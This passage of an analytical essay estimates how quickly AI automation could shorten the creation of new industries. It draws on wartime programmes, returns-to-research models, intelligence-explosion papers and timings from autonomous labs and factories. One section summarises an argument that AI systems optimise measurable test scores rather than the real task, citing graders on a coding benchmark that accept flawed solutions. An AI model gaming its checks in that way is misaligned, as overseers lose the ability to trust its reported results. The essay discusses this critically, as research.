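| Plutonium | June 1942 | Pilot reactor, November 1943 | February 1945 | 2 years 8 months |
| mRNA vaccines | January 2020 | Trial doses, spring 2020 | By March 2021 | About 14 months |
| Synthetic fuels | June 1980 | Two plants begun before the programme | Never reached its goal | None |

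The date of the first rubber comes from a wartime report, Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*.

Synthetic rubber fails the test for a new industry because Germany was already making Buna S, although the Americans built new equipment and a new supply chain. Penicillin comes closer because it was a new kind of medicine made in large volume, though producers adapted their tanks and methods from other fermentation industries. Plutonium was a new material that needed its own reactors and separation plants, but the quantities were small and the only customer was a government, so it was an industry only in a loose sense.

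Whether the Covid-19 vaccines count as a fast new industry depends on how one describes them. A Covid-19 vaccine took 14 months, but the vaccine industry already existed. mRNA medicines were a new kind of good, but research on them had begun decades earlier. A fair comparison would use the same description to judge both whether the industry was new and how quickly it was created.

The two programmes that took less than two years are also the least convincing examples of creating a new industry in that time. Penicillin and plutonium are better examples, and they took about three years each.

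### Choosing when to start the clock

Depending on the starting date, the same industry can be said to have taken one year or thirty. In 1990, American researchers injected mRNA into mice and found that the animals' muscle cells made the protein it encoded. Mass vaccination followed about 31 years later. Penicillin took about a year from Pfizer's purchase of the ice factory, but 16 from Fleming's observation. For rubber, the count could start from the target of January 1942, the German work of the 1930s or the first laboratory rubber in the nineteenth century. Plutonium is the exception, because the first shipment came less than five years after the element's discovery.

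The serial claim offers a way to choose which research time to count. Suppose a new industry depends on a material that another industry has only just begun to make. Chemists may have done much of the research before the material was available, and that work doesn't add to the delay. But experiments that need the material itself can't start until then, so the time they take counts. In 1944, for example, when plutonium from the pilot reactor reached Los Alamos, Manhattan Project physicists found that it was unsuitable for the gun-type bomb they had planned and had to switch to a different design.

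Some industries in an automated economy could start from finished research, as American rubber did, because laboratories have demonstrated many things that nobody yet makes in quantity. The short clock is reasonable for those industries. But if most of the research on an industry was finished before its predecessor opened, the new industry probably depended on that predecessor only for equipment or materials. The longer clock is better for industries that grow out of discoveries made with the previous industry's products, which would be more like plutonium.

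### What automation might have changed

People remember these programmes for their speed, so they are not a fair sample. Looking only at the fastest projects within each programme adds to the bias. The US government backed six Covid-19 vaccines but had authorised only three by the end of March 2021. In a chain of industries that each depend on the one before, some will probably take longer than the fastest example, and one slow industry delays all those after it.

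Each programme also had priority for scarce resources. The rubber plants competed with aviation fuel and other war industries for valves, pumps and heat exchangers, and usually won. Several programmes running at once couldn't all have priority, unless the economy could make much more equipment. An automated economy might be able to, but how fast it could create new industries would then depend on how fast it could expand its capacity to make equipment.

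Working at night would have given robots less of an advantage at Institute, because the crews building the rubber plant there already worked around the clock. To go faster, robots would have had to do each task more quickly or work in greater numbers on the same site without getting in each other's way.

None of these programmes had nearly as many researchers, or researchers as fast, as AI could provide, so they don't show how far research times might fall. They do allow a rough estimate of how long the remaining work would take. If DuPont had started in June 1942 with a finished reactor design and a prepared site, construction and first production at the wartime pace would still have taken about 16 months. A better design might have been easier to build, and AI might have prevented the year's delay that Jones caused in the rubber programme. For penicillin, the time saved would have depended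 on how many experiments with living mould the researchers could have skipped, and how many they could have run at once.

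## Estimating how much research the next technology needs

Automated researchers could shorten the research part of each generation of technology, but each advance tends to make the next harder to find. Progress speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the work. For AI software, some published estimates meet this condition and others don't. Computer chips have a much better record, although it owes a lot to growing budgets, test wafers and new equipment as well as to ideas.

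### The standard model of research

Economists usually describe research with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = c · R^a · A^(1−b)

A is the level of technology, for example the number of transistors on a chip or the work an AI system does per unit of computing. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the scale.

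The exponent a describes how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If a is lower, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

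Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · R^a · A^(−b). With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as the technology improves (unless b is 0). Suppose instead that machines do the research and their effort grows in proportion to A, so that R = k · A. This is a reasonable assumption for AI software, because if a system needs half as much computing, twice as many copies can run on the same chips. The growth rate becomes c · k^a · A^(a−b), which rises with A if a is larger than b and falls if a is smaller.

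If technology grows at a steady rate a and research effort grows at a steady rate b, the returns to research, r, equal a/b. This is the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

For example, if b = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

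| Returns to research | First doubling | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | Total for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 15.8 months | 192 months | 47 years |

A modest difference in r separates a technology that doubles every three months from one that takes 16 years to double. The pace also depends on b. If a is 1 and b varies instead, the eleventh doubling takes just under four months when r is 1.2 and about a century when r is 0.6. In both versions, the dividing line is r = 1.

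In the fast case, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that A would become infinite in less than eight years. Some limit that the formula leaves out would stop A's growth first.

### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired, then divided the technology's growth rate by that number. The result, called research productivity, had fallen in fields including farming, medicine and computer chips.

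The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By 2014, keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This fall in research productivity doesn't rule out acceleration, because it is compatible with high returns to research. Productivity fell because each researcher was working on a harder problem. But over that period the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, which gives an r of roughly 5.

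The value of r looks much lower for the whole economy. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought cite Bloom and his colleagues' estimate that research effort rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly the same. If a is 1, the corresponding value of b is 3.1, so r is only about 0.3.

The two results differ partly because they measure different things. For the whole economy, A is productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. Doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't come close to doubling productivity, and it doesn't double research effort either. The rule that r must exceed 1 holds only if each doubling of A also doubles R. If a doubling of A produced only a fifth of a doubling in R, r would have to exceed 5.

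### Returns to research in AI software

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate r by comparing improvements in AI software with the growth in research effort. They measure software by the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For language models, this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Allowing for improvements made after the main training, they estimate a halving time of about six months.

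The estimates of research effort come mostly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and measures effort by the number of researchers in a field. The table gives these values of r alongside those for hardware and the economy.

| Field | Estimated returns to research |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 0.3 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning and allocation) | 1.1 |
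| Image recognition | 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Graphics chips, 2006 to 2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware in general | about 7 |

Eth and Davidson then raise the software figure. Gains from better training, better prompting and faster running multiply one another, which might double r, and new abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing, because software researchers have had more computing power for their experiments every year, and some past discoveries may have been easy only because nobody had worked at that scale before.

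None of these adjustments has been measured, and together they are larger than the difference between an estimate that implies acceleration and one that implies slowdown. The underlying data are also imperfect because most of them concern the cost of training an AI system, while the number of automated researchers depends on the cost of running one.

Eth and Davidson respond to the worry about computing power by pointing out that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small trials. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. These are good reasons to think that the computing needed for experiments won't stop software progress, though they don't show that r stays above 1.

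Even returns below 1 would allow a burst of progress at first. Suppose AI takes over all software research, and the first doubling of performance takes one month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so performance would improve roughly 30-fold in under a year. With r at 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Why hardware may behave differently

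On these figures, hardware looks more likely to accelerate than software. Eth and Davidson suspect that the hardware estimates are somewhat too high, but even a value of 3 would be well above the threshold for acceleration. However, the two are hard to compare because research effort means something different in each case.

For hardware, the amount of research means all the money companies spent on research and development, including trial wafers, instruments and pilot lines as well as salaries. AI can multiply the thinking without multiplying the equipment and trials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a mismatch can stall progress. Suppose an AI system uses two procedures, each taking half of its computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if that one came to need no computing power, the total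 would fall by only half. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other procedure too. A chip project would hit the same limit if AI sped up the design but not the trial wafers.

Better hardware also adds to research effort only after a plant has made it in large numbers, and the standard formula leaves out this delay. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who doubled computing speed in two years, then worked twice as fast and doubled it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, until speed became infinite after four years. This works only if faster computers shorten every step, including building chip plants.

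Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, adds the delay back into the mathematics. Ord treats progress as repeated turns around a loop and shows that if every turn takes at least some fixed minimum time, growth can be extremely fast but can't become infinite at any date, however much each turn adds. His examples of how long a turn takes range from seconds for improving the program that steers an AI model, through months for a better training method, to decades for a successor to EUV lithography.

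His distinction between the time for one turn of the loop and the time for one doubling matters for the serial claim. A loop that takes a year and makes a technology 16 times better has a doubling time of three months, and so does a loop that takes three months and makes it twice as good. If each industry has to wait for the one before, only the second loop leaves time for several in a year. So a table of ever shorter doubling times, like the one for r = 1.2, is weak evidence that new industries could follow one another at the same pace. 80,000 Hours suggests that feedback loops outside software may take five to 20 years to transform society, compared with a few months for software.

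These estimates are also harder to apply to a new industry, because they all describe improvements to something that already works. Researchers could measure progress in chips by doublings of the transistor count, but EUV developers could not have predicted how long a bright enough light source would take from the returns to research on older lithography machines.

### A century of progress in ten years

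MacAskill and Moorhouse also conclude that technology would advance quickly, but for a different reason. They argue that AI companies keep adding chips and improving their software, which produces a huge number of AI researchers. These researchers speed up the rest of technology, so technology as a whole doesn't have to produce its own acceleration.

One estimate starts from trends in early 2025. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. Total research effort would therefore start to grow far faster than it ever has once AI does as much research as people do.

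They calculate how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would need, using the standard formula with a = 0.75 and b = 2.4, values based on Bloom and his colleagues' work. To make progress ten times faster immediately, effort has to rise about 21-fold, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find at ten times the usual rate, so effort has to grow another 40% a year to maintain that pace. Over ten years, the total increase is about 600-fold.

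In the conservative scenario, training runs can't get any larger, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about ten-million-fold in total. According to the formula, this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress at the usual rate.

Research also needs laboratories, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of what their conservative scenario supplies. They add that AI could plan each experiment very carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories.

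Their formula's weak point is that it lets more thinking make up for missing experiments without limit. In a footnote, they try a version in which additional researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to just under 20%. A century of progress in a decade requires 15%, and this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear". A century of progress in a decade is still plausible, but much less certain than the huge margin in their main calculation suggests.

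If every stage of development became ten times faster, a three-year chip generation would take 3.6 months, which would just fit the serial claim. EUV lithography would still have taken more than three years. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold speed-up is an average over all fields, and it could come from running more projects at once, without making any one factory product quicker to develop. They say that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could supply a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none.

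### Progress on what AI can measure

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automated AI research would produce broad ability. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that practice requires some way to tell success from failure. This is easy to get in programming, because the code is the task itself and a computer can test it. For most other work, AI companies have only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a machine chess from commentary rather than from games.

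AI researchers in a closed data centre would therefore improve their test scores without knowing whether they were improving at the real task. Reed's example is SWE-bench, a programming test where the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. More efficient learning wouldn't help where there is no data to learn from. He doesn't expect simulations to supply that data either, since they can't show what customers want before customers have chosen. He concludes that broad ability will come from putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

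Reed presents parts of this as a guess, and he is arguing against the idea of an all-round superintelligence, not discussing industrial research. Much of engineering is easier to score than the business and political tasks he has in mind. Engineers can measure how fast a chip runs, how much power it draws and how many of its copies work, so AI has a clear goal to pursue. But someone has to make a sample of a new material or machine before engineers can measure it, so the research again has to wait for physical experiments.

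His objection does weaken one step in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, the assumption that AI research effort counts equally in every field. If AI learns mostly where results are easy to check, the effort available for new industries is much smaller than the total. This shortage would probably hold back the first generations most. A factory full of robots produces the kind of practice data that Reed says is missing, so later generations would have more to learn from.

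Cunningham and colleagues include the same possibility in their model by separating narrow abilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which help produce other goods. Only the narrow abilities determine whether software progress accelerates, so AI could improve AI software faster and faster with little effect on the rest of industry.

### Evidence from AI research in 2026

AI companies report large gains from using their own systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic staff estimated their own productivity gain at roughly fourfold in the document that accompanied the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

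These figures are weak evidence of how much faster research has become. Some of the eightfold increase in code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. A larger share of computing is a sign of usefulness, but it also uses up resources. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These gains are also self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues still list a randomised trial of how more capable models affect research productivity among the data they want.

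Tests show that AI models have improved faster at some kinds of research work than at others. In early 2025, the best models could match experts on well-defined problems in AI research when both had up to about four hours. AI companies' reports on newer models show them generally beating people who had eight to 40 hours to solve optimisation problems, though these tests differ from the earlier ones. The newer models still rarely succeeded at complex debugging. In outside studies of whole research projects, Si and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. These results fit Reed's view that AI does best where it can check its own results.

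Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate without more chips or people. Their condition for acceleration is that the product of three numbers is above 1.

The first number is the return to research. It is set at 1 because the efficiency of AI software, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have all been roughly tripling each year. This is at the low end of Eth and Davidson's main range, partly because the estimate counts computing power as an input to research.

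The other two numbers link efficiency back to research through the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, a gain of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Doubling efficiency therefore adds only about 50% to research effort, and the product of the three numbers is about 0.6. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

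A single uncertain input could change the answer. The paper cites one estimate that AI software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double the return to research and raise the product to about 1.2. But if the computing that companies devote to AI researchers is growing as fast as OpenAI's figure suggests, total research effort may be growing much faster than threefold, and the return would be below 1. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

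The speed of progress won't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number like an epidemic's reproduction number to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. This can begin well before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic can start with a handful of cases. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below 1, for instance if companies keep buying more chips and hiring more people, as they have throughout the period these estimates cover.

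## Estimating how far tests, prototypes and production start-up can be shortened

For a fairly simple new product, automation could probably halve the time needed for experiments, tests, construction and ramp-up. To complete a generation in four months, this physical work would have to go about six times faster. Engineers can make up much of the difference by starting each generation before the previous one reaches volume production, but then a late fault in one product can ruin the work on its successor.

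### A 36-month example

Suppose a generation takes 36 months, of which 12 are design and 24 are physical work. If AI makes design 100 times faster, the design takes less than four days, but the generation still takes just over 24 months. Making design ten times faster again would save only about three more days. The general formula is

length = 12/d + 24/p

where d is the speed-up in design and p is the speed-up in physical work.

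| Design speed-up | Physical speed-up | Length of the generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36 months |
| 100 times | None | 24.1 months |
| 100 times | 2 times | 12.1 months |
| 100 times | 6.2 times | 4 months |
| 10 times | 8.6 times | 4 months |

We can see where a sixfold speed-up might come from by dividing the 24 months into stages: three months for experiments, four for prototypes, two for reliability tests, three for tooling, seven for building the plant and five for ramp-up. These are round numbers for something like a household robot or a battery pack, which an ordinary factory can make. A product that needs a new chip process would take much longer.

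### Experiments

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, was an early large trial of robots doing experiments without people. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it makes powders that calculations predict to be stable. A model trained on published recipes generates up to five recipes for each powder. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. Other models use the X-ray pattern to identify the compounds formed. If no recipe turns at least half of the sample into the target, the software uses the failed reactions to plan another.

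The lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days and made 36 of its 57 targets. That is about 21 recipes a day, roughly a tenth of the capacity given in Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*. Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 outright failures. The lab kept its samples at full temperature for only four hours, and Szymanski and colleagues say that longer heating and repeated grinding could have made the products purer. When they reground failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

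Those are the corrected figures. The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Other researchers doubted that the X-ray patterns were enough to identify the compounds, and that the compounds were new. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reclassified four compounds as inconclusive and removed one that had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" meant new to the software, not necessarily new to science. The correction came out in 2026, more than two years after the paper, so establishing what the lab had made took far longer than the 17 days of synthesis.

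At a newer Berkeley laboratory, heating takes up most of the time needed to make a sample. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that make battery materials in a sealed box filled with nitrogen, because air would spoil the materials. The robots handle each sample for about 76 minutes in total, while a heating cycle takes 21 hours on average. Even infinitely fast robots would therefore finish a sample only about 6% sooner. The lab has two furnaces that hold six samples each, which lets it process more samples but doesn't make any one of them finish sooner.

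An AI system planned most of these experiments from earlier results. Fei and colleagues report that one of the first 75 samples it proposed was good (1.33%), compared with four of the last 75 (5.33%). These are too few good samples to show how fast the system was learning. People still sealed the samples by hand before the X-ray measurement.

More furnaces save time when experiments don't depend on one another. But when each round has to wait for the results of the last, 30 rounds at 21 hours each take almost four weeks, however many samples each round has.

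Some chemistry goes much faster. A laboratory called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a light-emitting nanomaterial brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. It runs reactions in tiny flowing droplets and uses each result to help choose the next recipe. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that another nanocrystal laboratory, Rainbow, made 3,648 batches and then scaled up its synthesis 30-fold. That is a step towards manufacturing, though a factory would need a much larger increase.

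Large numbers of experiments can still take months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project in which an AI model directed an automated laboratory, run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to find a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months and cut the cost of a test protein by 40%. Improving this known process took longer than a whole four-month generation.

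Robots gain much of their advantage over people by working around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so a robot that never stops works about four times as long as a chemist with a 40-hour week. *The Mobile Robotic Process Chemist* (Brass, Veeramani and colleagues, 2026) estimates from measured timings that a robot running several reactors could complete 12 times as many reactions a week as a human chemist. The remaining factor of about three must come from using several reactors, so no individual reaction has to go faster. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) puts the A-Lab at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. That figure probably also reflects the number of samples in progress, since a furnace takes as long for a robot as for a person. When a rack jams at night, work stops until a student logs in to fix it.

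New industries would often need experiments that nobody has automated yet. Autonomous laboratories can usually run only the procedures that specialists set up for them. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use AI agents for this setup. The agents build a computer model of the laboratory from photographs, plan the robots' movements in it and practise the delicate movements on the real equipment. In one demonstration, after a person approved the plan, the system prepared a plate of 96 quantum-dot samples, sealed it and loaded it into a measuring instrument. The samples then spent eight hours at 60 °C. If such systems become reliable, they could remove weeks or months of engineering from the start of a new research programme, but they would not shorten the eight hours of heating.

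So far, automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate at which researchers discover and make materials, according to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026). *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) estimates that it typically takes 10 to 20 years to get from a laboratory discovery to a commercial product. In the 36-month example, cutting experiments from three months to one looks reasonable if each round takes a day or less and about 30 rounds are enough.

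### Prototypes

A prototype shows how the parts work together, which experiments on separate materials can't show. Phone makers spend much of the time in their trial builds waiting for parts. Robots with spare machine tools and 3D printers could make many parts within days.

Simulation can reduce the number of builds, but it can also miss a lot. Even chips, which engineers simulate more thoroughly than almost any other product, are rarely good enough to sell in their first version. Physics-based models work best where engineers already understand the materials and how they fail, and engineers in a new industry know least about this at the start.

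A company can also build 50 different versions at once instead of correcting one version 50 times. This saves a lot of time when engineers can guess in advance what might go wrong. It works less well when one fault hides another. For example, if a motor fails after an hour, engineers don't learn how the gearbox would have held up after a week.

Some prototypes also have a long minimum build time. Rapidus promises urgent wafers in 15 days, but even at that speed two successive versions of a chip would take a month, not counting packaging and tests. For a product made from ordinary parts, finishing all the builds in two months instead of four months would be fast but believable.

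### Reliability tests

Engineers often use heat to find out sooner whether a product will last, because many of the reactions that wear out electronics run faster at high temperatures. The usual formula is

speed-up = exp[(E/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the energy barrier to the reaction, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for chips, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C. A standard test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, therefore produces as much ageing as almost nine years of use at 55 °C. At 150 °C the chip would age about 260 times as fast, and the same amount of ageing would take less than two weeks.

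But a hotter test is more likely to give the wrong result. At 150 °C, plastic can soften as it never would in normal use, so the product may fail for an irrelevant reason. The result also depends heavily on E. If E were 0.4 electronvolts instead of 0.7, the six-week test at 125 °C would represent only about 16 months of use. Engineers know E for many familiar failures. For a new material, they would have to measure it by ageing samples at several temperatures and waiting for failures even at the lowest.

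Testing more units at once helps to find rare, random faults. Running 10,000 units for 100 hours gives as many total hours of testing as running 1,000 units for 1,000 hours. But the shorter test reveals very little about wear, because none of its units has run for more than 100 hours.

Battery tests are harder to shorten. A thousand cycles, each with an hour of charging and an hour of discharging, take 12 weeks. Charging faster heats the battery and can cause damage that ordinary use wouldn't.

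A manufacturer can start selling a product while the longest tests are still running, which makes sense if repairs are cheap. The risk is greater for machines that will build the next industry, because the same fault could stop several factories at once. The example allows one and a half months for reliability tests instead of two months, which is enough time for one 1,000-hour test.

### Tooling and the choice of machines

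Tooling means the moulds, dies, fixtures and special machines that a factory needs for a particular product. Spare capacity would remove most of the wait for a mould. The toolmaker would still have to make trial parts, measure them and correct the mould, so cutting the time from three months to one would be a good result. Heavy equipment takes longer even without a queue. A large power transformer, for instance, takes about three months to build.

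How much tooling a new product needs depends on whether general-purpose robots or specialised machines make it. The robots can switch to a new product when they get new instructions, while specialised machines must first be designed and built but then work much faster.

Eric Drexler argues for specialised machinery in *Toward deep automation*. He imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make whole products, or a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion and pass the product on. If the robots and devices worked at the same speed, both factories would have the same output. But Drexler supposes that a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, so the chain makes 1,000 times as much for the same money. His numbers are illustrative, but robots with good hands are expensive,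 and he cites a hand that cost €110,000 in 2022.

The comparison assumes that the chain already exists. Drexler expects AI to design the special machines quickly and computer-controlled tools to make their parts. He sees flexible robots as useful mainly for assembling these one-off machines, and calls such tasks "among the most challenging and least important aspects of automation" because they are infrequent. He is right about a factory that makes the same thing for years, but an economy that opened a new industry every four months would regularly have to assemble new machinery, and production couldn't start until the machinery was finished.

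General-purpose robots may be fast enough to get an industry started. Suppose a new household machine takes 50 hours to assemble by hand. Making 100,000 a year would take five million hours, which 625 robots could supply if each worked 8,000 hours a year. Specialised machinery would be far cheaper for making ten million a year, but the industry could meet the volume test without it. The factory could install the faster line later, though it would then have to ramp up production a second time.

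Robots with hands can only replace work that people do with their hands. A product that needs a new kind of furnace, press or lithography machine still has to wait for that machine to be built. SemiAnalysis describes general-purpose robots for low-skill jobs as being in early pilots, while pre-programmed robots are standard in car and electronics factories. Even giving a pre-programmed robot a new task can be slow, because skilled programmers are scarce, according to AMT's *AI-Enabled Robotics for High-Mix Manufacturing* (2026). AI could relieve this shortage sooner than it could make up for a missing machine. Forethought expects people and specialised robots to share the work at first, and robots that can do all human physical labour to come later.

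### Building the plant

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is a well-known example of fast construction. It went from permits to an electricity connection in 168 working days, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. The article gives this as about six months, though it would be almost eight with five-day weeks. Caixin Global (2021) dates the approval to July 2018. Builders broke ground in January 2019, and trial production began that October, about 15 months after approval and nine after groundbreaking. Tesla's battery plant in Nevada had taken twice as long to start production, according to Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020).

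Tesla has since built a plant in Shanghai even faster. Motor1's *Satellites reveal Tesla's 'secret' about megafactory in China* reports that construction of a factory for large storage batteries began on 23 May 2024 and took seven months. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) gives nine months from groundbreaking to official operation, three months less than for the car plant. The factory covers 200,000 square metres and can make 10,000 battery units a year.

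Both factories made products Tesla already knew how to make, and the local authorities were eager to help. A plant for a new kind of product would also have to wait for decisions about its layout and equipment. But robots might build faster than these crews did. They could work at night, if the crews didn't already, and other factories could make large sections of the building in advance.

Extra robots can help only up to a point, because some steps must wait for others. Builders need foundations before walls, and a roof before they install delicate equipment. They usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, although it can carry some load within days, and heat can harden factory-made panels sooner. Then someone has to connect the machines and check that they work together. Building a new factory the size of Tesla's battery plant in three and a half months, half the time Tesla needed,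 would be extraordinarily fast.

Companies could save more time by putting up standard buildings before they know what will go into them. They would then only have to install the equipment, much as TSMC is doing in its existing clean rooms. But they would have to keep a stock of empty buildings, some of which will turn out to have the wrong floor, power supply or ventilation.

### Ramp-up

A finished plant usually starts far below its planned output. Musk predicted 1,000 cars a week in Shanghai by the end of 2019, about half the rate that the volume test requires. ClubAlfa reports that the plant took more than 30 months to make its first million cars and 387 days to make the second. Part of the difference came from expansion, since Tesla added a second model at the end of 2020. The line can now finish a car every 30 seconds, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory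 marks 4 million vehicles*.

During ramp-up, engineers look for the causes of defects and stoppages, change something and see whether it helped. AI can shorten the search for causes to minutes, but engineers still have to run products through the line to test each change. In a typical advanced chip plant, four months allow only one full trial, while Rapidus's schedule for urgent orders would allow eight. A car spends much less time on the line, so carmakers can try many more changes in the same period.

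Several identical production lines can test different changes at the same time, and a factory can raise its output by copying a line that works, as Pfizer did with its vaccine mixers. Neither method helps much until one line works well enough to copy.

Robots can also make a ramp-up harder. In the 1980s, General Motors tried to build a factory in Michigan that would run without people. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports that the robots couldn't tell car models apart or paint properly, and that the company eventually closed the plant. Unmanned production worked better at Fanuc, a Japanese company. According to Freitas and Merkle, it opened a factory in 1981 where robots made other robots, and one or two of the three daily shifts ran with nobody present. Today's robots can see much better than those at General Motors, but a new product would still put them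 in situations nobody had prepared for. Even cutting the ramp-up from five months to two and a half would require few such surprises.

### Adding up the stages

The shortened times in the table are judgements based on the evidence for each stage, and any of them could easily be wrong by half.

| Stage | Months in the example | Months after speed-up | What takes up the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
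| Experiments | 3 | 1 | Rounds that depend on earlier results |
| Prototypes | 4 | 2 | Building and correcting successive versions |
| Reliability tests | 2 | 1.5 | Ageing |
| Tooling | 3 | 1 | Trial parts and corrections |
| Plant construction | 7 | 3.5 | Work that has to happen in order |
| Ramp-up | 5 | 2.5 | Trials on the production line |
| Total | 24 | 11.5 | |

The total is about half of the original 24 months, so the generation would last almost a year if each stage waited for the one before. A company in a hurry would start building the plant as soon as the experiments ended and make the tools during the reliability tests. The total would then fall to seven months, because only experiments, prototypes, tests and ramp-up would add to it. The company would be paying for a plant before anyone knew whether the product worked, as happened with the Covid-19 vaccines.

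Chips would take much longer. Halving the time that TSMC needs to build a plant and ramp it up would still leave one and a half to two and a half years.

### Starting the next generation on prototypes

A company can use a new product in research before volume production begins. In the seven-month schedule, good prototypes exist after three months. If work on a second industry starts then, that industry reaches volume production in month 10, and a third, started three months later, reaches it in month 13. A new industry then opens every three months, although each takes seven months to develop. Without this overlap, the three would open in months 7, 14 and 21.

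This schedule works only if the second industry needs no more than a few prototypes of the first product until its own ramp-up. If builders need large numbers of that product to equip the second factory, they can't start construction until month 7. The second industry would then open in month 13, and a new industry would open every six months. This slower case is closer to the full research and production loop.

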